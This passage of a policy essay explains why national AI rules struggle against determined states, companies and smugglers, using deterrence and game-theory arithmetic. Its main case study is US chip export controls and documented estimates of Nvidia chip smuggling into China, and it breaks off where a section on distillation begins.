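# Why laws and treaties struggle to constrain determined actors in international AI development

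## The argument that rules bind only the willing

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through national law. China requires developers to register and test their models, the European Union has its AI Act, and the United States restricts the export of advanced computer chips. But the AI industry is international. Taiwanese factories make chips to American designs, Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download, and engineers move between countries. Many politicians and executives conclude that AI rules bind only those willing to follow them, and that a country which restrains its developers hands the lead to one that doesn't.

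That conclusion is about determined actors, meaning states, companies, networks or people willing to accept heavy losses and high risk to do what a rule forbids. Most firms obey most laws without anyone watching them. The dispute is over whether the few determined actors are enough to defeat a rule's purpose.

### Chips, compute, training and weights

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers start with random weights. To train the model, they run text, images or other data through it, measure its errors, adjust the weights slightly to reduce those errors, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Training runs on specialised chips. The American company Nvidia leads the market for these chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones.

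Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and often express a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the field's dominant method has for at least a decade turned more data and computing power into steadily better performance. Frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, therefore come from the few organisations that can afford the largest clusters of chips. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, calls compute "the most important ingredient" in developing them.

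Chips are much easier to control than model weights. They are expensive and come from a handful of factories, and a cluster of tens of thousands needs a building and a large power supply. Weights fit on ordinary storage devices and cost almost nothing to copy. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, no authority can recall the weights, and running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Even a developer that keeps its weights secret has to sell its model's answers to customers, and a rival can train its own model on those answers, a practice known as distillation.

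The capability-governance gap is the distance between what AI systems can do, or who can build them, and what current rules can control. It can widen when the best models improve or when an older capability spreads to people the rules do not reach. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later a successor could complete tasks that take twelve hours. By the same account, the inspection regimes behind arms treaties took decades to build.

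### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A state enforces its laws within its own territory. It may claim extraterritorial reach, meaning authority over people or companies abroad, but to use it the state needs some hold on them, such as assets to seize or a market to close.
2. The inputs and products of AI cross borders.
3. An actor who values the prize above the expected penalty will evade the rule, by moving to where it does not apply or by hiding.
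4. For some risks one evader is enough. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would endanger everyone if its developer lost control of it, wherever that developer was.
5. Restraint therefore costs those who comply and may protect nobody.

The argument relies heavily on the claim that one evader is enough to cause a catastrophe. Ordinary regulation can work despite some cheating. If nine factories in ten cut their emissions, the air gets cleaner. When one developer can cause a catastrophe alone, the others' compliance doesn't make it any smaller. But partial restraint can still make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If five of them stop, it falls to about 23%, even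 though the other five have changed nothing. Restraint protects nobody only if some evader is nearly certain to cause the disaster anyway, or if restraint by some makes the rest more dangerous. In the American debate, people who make the argument usually believe one or the other about China.

### When a penalty deters

The claim that actors evade when the prize exceeds the expected penalty has a standard form in economics, which goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime and punishment in 1968. A penalty deters when

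p × S ≥ B

where p is the chance of being caught and punished, S is the size of the penalty to the offender, and B is the gain from breaking the rule.

In a made-up example, a trader can make $1 million by smuggling a shipment of chips. Being caught would mean fines, confiscation and prison, which the trader would pay $5 million to avoid. At a 10% chance of punishment, the expected penalty is $500,000, so the trader goes ahead. At 20% the trader breaks even, and above that the expected penalty exceeds the profit. The authorities could also leave the chance at 10% and double the penalty. People who like gambles respond more to the odds of conviction than to the length of the sentence, but the state can deter smuggling by raising either one.

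A government that expects superintelligence to bring decisive military advantage is much harder to deter. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, who oppose an AI race, write that its participants see the stakes as "absolute, unassailable military dominance" for the winner and possible annihilation for whoever comes second. If the government values that prize at 100 and rates the harm from the worst sanctions it might face at 20, deterring it would take a p of 5, a 500% chance of punishment, so even certain punishment would fail.

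The real p is also lower for a state than for a trader, because someone must both detect the breach and respond to it. Courts routinely jail smugglers, but sanctions on a major power also hurt the countries that impose them, and force against a nuclear power risks war. If the chance of detection is 90% and the chance of a serious response after detection is 20%, p is only 18%.

These figures assume that the offending state keeps its prize after the punishment. If other states find the project early enough to stop it, the offender loses the 100 as well as suffering the 20, so S becomes 120 and the required p falls to 83%. That is still hard to achieve but, at least on paper, no longer impossible, so early detection can be worth more than harsh sanctions against a state.

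B is also a belief and may be wrong. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that spies might steal the weights of a leading model and wipe out much of the lead at little cost. A government that took this seriously would value the prize at less than 100.

### Four kinds of determined actor

For these reasons, states are the hardest actors to constrain, and they can also shelter others. A state can run a covert project (AI development hidden from the parties to an agreement that forbids it) on its own territory, protected by its own secrecy laws.

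Companies want market share and revenue, which are large but finite, and they have assets, customers and executives that some government can reach. Their exposure depends on which government that is. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports races purely between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. A company backed by its home government faces a much lower p at home, and a foreign regulator has leverage only through the company's business abroad.

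Smuggling networks correspond to the traders in the example. They respond to prices and risks, and individual members are easy enough to deter or jail. But members are replaceable, because as long as a determined buyer remains, each arrest raises the reward for the next person willing to carry chips.

Small groups, such as terrorist cells or a few skilled criminals, cannot afford to train a frontier model, but they can download an open-weight one. Some of them don't fear punishment, so penalties don't deter them. They are limited by what they can obtain, so the rules that matter for small groups are those that apply to publishers and suppliers.

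### Two games that look alike

So far the gain B has been a fixed number, but between two rival states, each one's gain depends on what the other does. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, models this in two quite different ways. In both tables below, each cell gives state X's payoff first and state Y's second, and higher numbers are better.

The first is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Y restrains | Y races |
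|---|---|---|
| **X restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **X races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

X does better by racing whether Y restrains itself (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). The same is true for Y, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if both held back. Promises and trust don't help, because even a state that felt sure of its rival's restraint would do better by racing.

The second is an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. These are their numbers:

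| | Y restrains | Y races |
|---|---|---|
| **X restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **X races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here X prefers restraint if Y restrains itself (10 against 2) and prefers racing only if Y races (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning neither side gains by changing course alone. Which one results depends on how confident each side is that the other will hold back. With these payoffs, X should hold back if it thinks the chance of Y's restraint is above one in nine, or about 11%. That is a low threshold, but it depends heavily on the 0 that X receives if it holds back while Y races. If that payoff is −100 instead, to represent the annihilation that Goldstein and Salib mention, X needs to be about 93% sure.

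What an AI agreement needs depends on which game describes AI development. In an assurance game, verification (checking that the other party is keeping the agreement) may be enough by itself, because a state that can see its rival holding back wants to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the parties also need enforcement, meaning a penalty for cheating. In the first table, a state gains 4 − 3 = 1 by racing against a restrained rival, so the deterrence inequality applies again, and the expected penalty p × S must be at least 1.

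Katzke and Futerman argue that AI is the assurance game, starting from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of so powerful a system would be ruinous for the state that built it. Even if the state kept control, the system would concentrate power in so few hands that liberal democracy there might not survive. A state that believed all this would not want to race against a rival that was holding back. One of their examples shows how fragile this conclusion is. Suppose the United States thinks that building the system carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that abstaining carries a 20% risk of China building it, which it regards as equally bad. The United States will go ahead despite the risk to humanity, because it considers abstaining more dangerous.

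Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the type of game as dependent on how much states fear catastrophe. In their model, two states choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% chance of disaster, a figure drawn from expert surveys. The same effect appears in the first table above if we subtract 0.15 × C from every cell in which either state races, where C is the loss each state would suffer in a disaster. Racing against a rival that pauses then yields 4 − 0.15C, which falls below the 3 from mutual restraint once C exceeds about 6.7. If the rival races, racing is still better than pausing alone. A higher estimate of the danger is therefore enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

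The full model by Roussel and colleagues adds the size of one side's lead, the value of winning and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, and it yields four "worlds". When fear of catastrophe is high enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. With somewhat less fear, they face the assurance problem. With little fear, both race, especially when neither has much of a lead. The fourth world is the awkward one for any agreement, because the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard races, seeing a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues think perceptions of the risk are rising, but they concede that the space for a moratorium "currently appears limited".

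### The argument in current politics

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. President Donald Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He did allow that there could be some guardrails. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) called slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage". Leavy argues partly that China already leads in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads in six months of Qwen, a Chinese family of models.

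People who want a slowdown accept much of the same logic. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to pace development. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the signatories openly say no laboratory can slow down alone. Anthropic wrote in June that the incentive to defect quietly from a pause would be "enormous". In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Gordon Goldstein (2026) judged that China is "unlikely to play ball", but still favoured a collective attempt despite the steep odds.

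Critics mostly dispute how the argument portrays China. Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and warn that an American sprint could provoke the race it is meant to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the story of a race between the two countries began as a fiction, and that the actual race is among mainly American companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that over four years China has issued the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations without dramatically slowing innovation. This is evidence against the idea that only Western firms carry a regulatory burden. It is weaker evidence about whether China would pause, since a government can require developers to register their models while urging them to build stronger ones.

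*America First*, a 2026 essay, objects that slowing progress on American models might slow everyone, even without a treaty, if Chinese laboratories make much of their progress by learning from those models. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation without much data behind it, and the argument would fail if Chinese laboratories could push ahead on their own.

Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts the distrust but disputes what follows from it. Wagman, who once headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks perfect verification is impossible but unnecessary. Wagman argues that the aim should be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance is the better strategy, which means raising p and S until they outweigh B. Sources disagree about how high p can go. AI Frontiers' *An International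 AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors could make it extremely difficult to hide a forbidden training run, whereas Anthropic considers training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

### Results short of prevention

A rule that fails to prevent an activity can still be useful by delaying it, making it more expensive or keeping it small, but much of this debate treats rules as either working or failing.

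Delaying an evader matters more when a technology moves fast. *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete at roughly four months. On that trend, if a rule keeps an evader one year behind the leader, the evader's models can complete tasks only one eighth as long as the leader's. But a delay only postpones the danger, so its value depends on what others do in that time.

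If a smuggled chip sells for twice the normal price, the same money buys half the compute. Some would-be developers drop out, but a rich state may pay the higher price. A hidden project also has to stay small enough to escape notice, which limits its computing power. With 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, and everything else equal, the same training run takes ten times as long.

These effects have to be weighed against the rule's effects on those who obey it, which differ between pauses and export controls, laws that require a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. A country that pauses its own laboratories slows itself but not the evader, unless the evader relied on its models. Withholding chips slows the other side, mainly at the cost of lost sales. The argument that rules bind only the willing is therefore much stronger against self-restraint than against denying technology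 to others, which is why so many who oppose a pause support export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Smugglers get some chips through regardless, so judging the controls requires measuring how many arrive, how late and at what price.

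## United States chip export controls and smuggling to China

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have still taken hundreds of thousands of them there. Researchers can now estimate the size of this trade from court papers, press investigations and customs records, though the most detailed estimate still ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

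### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. It rates a chip by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations the chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have needed a licence for China, and so have some weaker chips with high performance for their size.

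BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence even for goods that other buyers can get without one. It added Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, in 2019. A listed company can avoid the licence requirement by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended that change for a year from November 10, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal.

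Most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a law that covered only exports from the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. BIS widened the rule in December 2024 through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), published in the Federal Register. TSMC has good reason to comply because it depends on American tools and customers.

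The United States relies on other governments to stop China from making equivalent chips itself. The Dutch company ASML is almost the only maker of the advanced lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment. The Netherlands and Japan restrict these exports under their own laws. Chinese factories therefore use older machines, which lowers their yield, the share of chips that work. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reported yields below 50% at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, compared with 90% at TSMC on a comparable process.

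### Four years of changes

The first version of the chip rule, which BIS released on October 7, 2022, applied only to chips that combined high arithmetic performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but nearly the same arithmetic performance. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s over the following year, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

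In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for link speed and tightened the limits on arithmetic performance. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic performance of its contemporary, the H200, but moves data in and out of memory very quickly. Training depends mainly on arithmetic, while running a finished model depends heavily on memory speed, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for running models. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s.

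In April 2025, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip, which froze orders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person, warning that the company would lose $5.5 billion. In July, Nvidia announced that it would get its licences. China then restricted H20 imports, so the US reversal did not bring the sales back.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) went further and made licences possible for the much stronger H200. Its conditions cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to US customers, and require the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers. Huang said in March 2026 that Nvidia was restarting H200 production for China (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). ChinaTalk left the H200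 out of its count because the orders were still unconfirmed and seemed to be in "regulatory limbo".

BIS tightened policy again in November 2026 with a rule restricting the supply of chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule also formally scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

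### How smuggled chips reach China

Smugglers usually start with a legitimate purchase. A company in Southeast Asia orders servers from a manufacturer, says it will use them there, and passes whatever checks the seller makes. Brokers then move the servers to China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that Chinese sellers described using overseas shell companies and relabelling shipments as tea or toys. The think tank also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips.

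The trade is fairly open inside China because selling these chips breaks no Chinese law. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, retells the story of a broker who ordered so many chips (2,400) that Nvidia sent its own staff to check the installation.

The research organisation C4ADS (2026) searched public records and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months, as part of larger contracts. It also found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These sums are far smaller than those in the criminal cases, and C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade.

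The largest prosecution involves servers from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia technology to China. Prosecutors say the defendants used a pass-through company and set up dummy servers to show inspectors after the real ones had left. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) reports that one defendant pleaded guilty in October, one has pleaded not guilty and one is a fugitive. Supermicro says it is cooperating and that the alleged conduct violated its policies.

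An updated indictment, unsealed on December 8, 2026, added a Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors accuse the executive of working with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, to finance the servers and arrange their shipment. US authorities believe the executive is in China, out of their reach. Megaspeed has called its business legitimate and lawful. Shortly before the indictment, Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed and promised to look further.

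American courts have confirmed only a small part of the alleged trade. Of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case, the March indictment explicitly traces $510 million worth of servers to China, according to Epoch AI. A plea deal in a separate case covers 1,776 H100s.

Another suspected leak involved the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese company. Engineers who took apart Huawei processors later found the same designs inside. By one estimate that Blablová and Rahman cite, TSMC shipped more than two million of these chips to Huawei shell companies after the controls took effect. TSMC says it followed the rules. It stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. US authorities were still investigating in mid-2025, when the possible fine was more than $1 billion.

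### The smuggler's calculation

The press reports behind Epoch AI's case list describe one broker who bought 4,800 chips for $180 million and sold them for $230 million, and another who sold about $50 million worth of chips for $103 million. Each made roughly $50 million before expenses. If the chance of punishment is 25%, deterring such a deal would take a penalty as bad for the smuggler as losing $200 million. CNAS thinks the documented cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties above $200 million, so on paper American law comes close to deterring deals of this size.

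Some of the accused are beyond the courts' reach, and the authorities are short of staff. The Center for a New American Security estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

No treaty obliges transit countries to help enforce US chip controls, but Washington has asked for their help and received some. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. The OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) records that Malaysian customs seized 72 servers there in June 2026. The servers, worth $13 million, were falsely declared as computer components and bound for another Asian country. Singapore has arrested three people over servers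 worth $390 million. An agreement among supplier and transit countries could make such seizures more common, but it would not reach the buyers in China, which has no reason to join an agreement aimed at its own companies.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Smuggled chips leave the legal supply chain outside China and are sold inside China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow twice, once from each end. Both estimates come from Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to see how widely the totals vary.

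The first estimate starts with allegations of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The model discounts this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have arrived, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

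The scaling depends on the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators or reporters have found. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25% and a 90% range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote in the same report gives the upper end as 60%. Working backwards from the median result, roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents of known diversion remain after the discounts. Dividing that by different detection rates gives:

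| Assumed detection rate | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | about 530,000 |
| 60% | about 220,000 |
| 80% | about 165,000 |

The evidence for the 25% figure is thin. Epoch AI drew on studies of tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33%. It reasoned that chip smuggling is easier to detect after the fact than to intercept, because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

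The second estimate, based on resale in China, multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, the model uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers and, generally, 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year. It then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer, assuming that dealers handle about 82% of the trade. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips, and dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000. For both years together, the full calculation gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

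Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is closer to the resale estimate, even though the diversion estimate gets more weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging random draws from such distributions raises the median. For example, if two methods each give 1, 1 or 10 with equal probability, the median of each is 1, but the median of their average is 5.5. Averaging also narrows the range. That is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent, and several cases appear in the evidence for both.

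The December indictment casts further doubt on the diversion estimate. Epoch AI lists about 141,000 H100-equivalents under Supermicro and another 111,000 under Megaspeed, on the understanding that the two cases involved different companies and suppliers. Prosecutors now allege that Megaspeed helped finance Supermicro servers. If both entries include some of the same machines, Epoch AI has counted them twice and the estimate is too high.

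By the central estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, but only about 3% of the world's. This smuggled compute roughly equaled what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. At the top of the estimated range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

### Other estimates

CNAS had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk used that estimate for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure to that unit.

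| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Much of the gap for 2025 comes from different assumptions about the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, which each count as around two and a half H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s.

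The similarity of the three results is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS number, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS work would affect all three. Single news stories can also shift the results. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public and was added.

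Customs records offer a more independent check. A September 2026 analysis, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. One would expect such a gap if exporters hid the servers from Malaysian customs and importers, who were breaking no Chinese law, declared them on arrival. The gap is not proof of smuggling, because trade statistics also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a port in transit. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate.

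Smuggled chips seem to reach China within a few months of their release. Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, at the end of 2024. The Supermicro indictment dates the first diversions of B200s to April 2025, and by that summer the Financial Times had found that the B200 was the most widely available smuggled chip. Smugglers add a sizeable premium. In one of the two deals above, the resale price was 28% higher than the purchase price, and in the other it was about double. A well-funded Chinese company can afford this, and CNAS cites a 2024 report that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

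### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting capacity in a foreign data centre over the internet or having one built for them. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally allowed this in April 2026, so it excludes such use from its smuggling figures.

In June 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report. If the report is right, the chips stayed outside China, as the export rules intended, but the models built on them still went there.

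ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could reach about a million H100-equivalents this way, more than from any other source:

| Source of compute | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

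The figure for foreign data centres is the least certain of the four. It rests partly on guesses about large projects in Southeast Asia, and when ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud providers how much of their computing serves Chinese companies, none would answer. ChinaTalk also doubts that this capacity is much use for training large models, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centres. That objection looks weak, because the heavy traffic during training runs between chips in the same building, and the engineers with the hard drives carried their data instead of sending it. A better reason for doubt is that the capacity is spread over many sites, while a large training run needs its chips close together.

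BIS (2026) said its November 2026 rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Twelve million TPP is only about 760 H100s. Existing data centres above that level have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company.

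The limit applies to each data centre, or to several that share work as one system, so Chinese customers could still rent the equivalent of just under 760 H100s at each of many unconnected sites. That is enough to run models for users but awkward for training one. Suppliers are also liable only for what they know, which gives customers an incentive to hide who they are. Nobody can yet tell how much capacity the rule will remove.

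### Chips the government allowed

Smuggling supports the argument that rules constrain only those willing to follow them, because smugglers break the rules anyway. Most of the other compute in ChinaTalk's table does not support it, because that compute was obtained legally. Nvidia sold the H800 and the H20 in compliance with a rule that the US government had written badly or had chosen not to tighten, and Washington had not banned renting chips in Malaysia.

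Legal sales of the A800, H800 and H20 gave China about 378,000 H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's count, more than twice what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2024. Future licences could add much more. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) considered a scenario in which the United States exports three million H200s to China in 2026. Since an H200 has about the same arithmetic performance as an H100, that would be more than four times Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. CFR calculates that China could not match that amount with its own production until at least 2028 or 2029.

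Governments can have good reasons to loosen export controls. They may want sales for their companies or concessions in a trade negotiation, or they may have changed their minds about the danger. When a government licenses chip sales to China, it has chosen not to withhold those chips, so the sales are little evidence of whether it could have done so.

### What China still lacks

Smuggling on this scale has not brought China close to the United States in computing power. Using customs and production data, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covered only large installations, had put the shares at about 75% and 15%.

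Huawei's limited production explains part of the gap. Epoch AI expects the company to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia is expected to make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. Huawei's strongest chip this year has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

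The main bottleneck in China's domestic AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. China makes very little of it. According to Epoch AI's figures, about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, so part of China's domestic production also relies on evading the controls. Smuggling cannot easily make up the shortfall. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

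Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows roughly what Chinese chips can do at scale. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it cost about $6.4 billion and has the computing power of an estimated 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Smugglers have brought about eight times Horinger's capacity into China, by Epoch AI's median estimate, but much of it came in small lots. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well anyone else could repair them.

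The export controls explain only part of the gap in chips between American and Chinese companies. American companies would probably have bought more anyway, because they have more money to spend. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, Chinese companies clearly wanted more than the rules let them buy. They spent almost $18 billion on H20s, a deliberately weakened chip, in little more than a year, then paid smugglers' premiums for better chips.

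### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Opponents of the controls argue that they will fail in the long run because they push China to build its own chip industry. There is evidence for this. Nvidia once had about 90% of the Chinese AI chip market, and by May 2025 Huang put its share at 50%. Epoch AI found that after the H20 restrictions stopped Nvidia's official exports, Huawei overtook it as China's main source of new AI compute, at least on paper. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are starting to train some. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes how Huawei, without access to the best factories, links many weaker chips into tightly connected systems. A Huawei executive quoted in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* claimed that Chinese firms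 had largely overcome the American curbs.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with Huawei's output. Replacing Nvidia inside China is also much easier when Nvidia's exports have stopped, and Chinese developers can have less computing power overall even as Chinese chipmakers gain a larger share of the restricted market.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, disputes the common view that the United States should sell more chips to China to keep customers away from Huawei. IFP argues that Huawei already lacks the manufacturing capacity to meet demand. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales add to China's compute without slowing Huawei down. This argument depends on controls on chipmaking equipment continuing to limit Chinese production, and it would weaken if Chinese factories caught up. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography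 machines before 2030, and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until then.

China was pursuing self-reliance in chips before the export controls existed. Its 2017 national AI plan identified hardware as a weakness, and the state has since subsidized the industry heavily. The controls probably made the effort more urgent, and they gave Chinese companies a reason to put up with worse chips and unreliable software. But when Washington allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip, which suggests that the Chinese government wants its companies to depend less on American chips whether or not the United States will sell them.

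## Copying AI capabilities across borders

Chinese developers can make up for some of the chips they lack by learning from American models. Export controls do little to prevent this, because capabilities are much harder to contain than chips. Smuggled chips have to get past customs, where officers can seize them. Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, takes nothing from the owner's computers and sends no goods across a border. When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without training their own.

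### How distillation works

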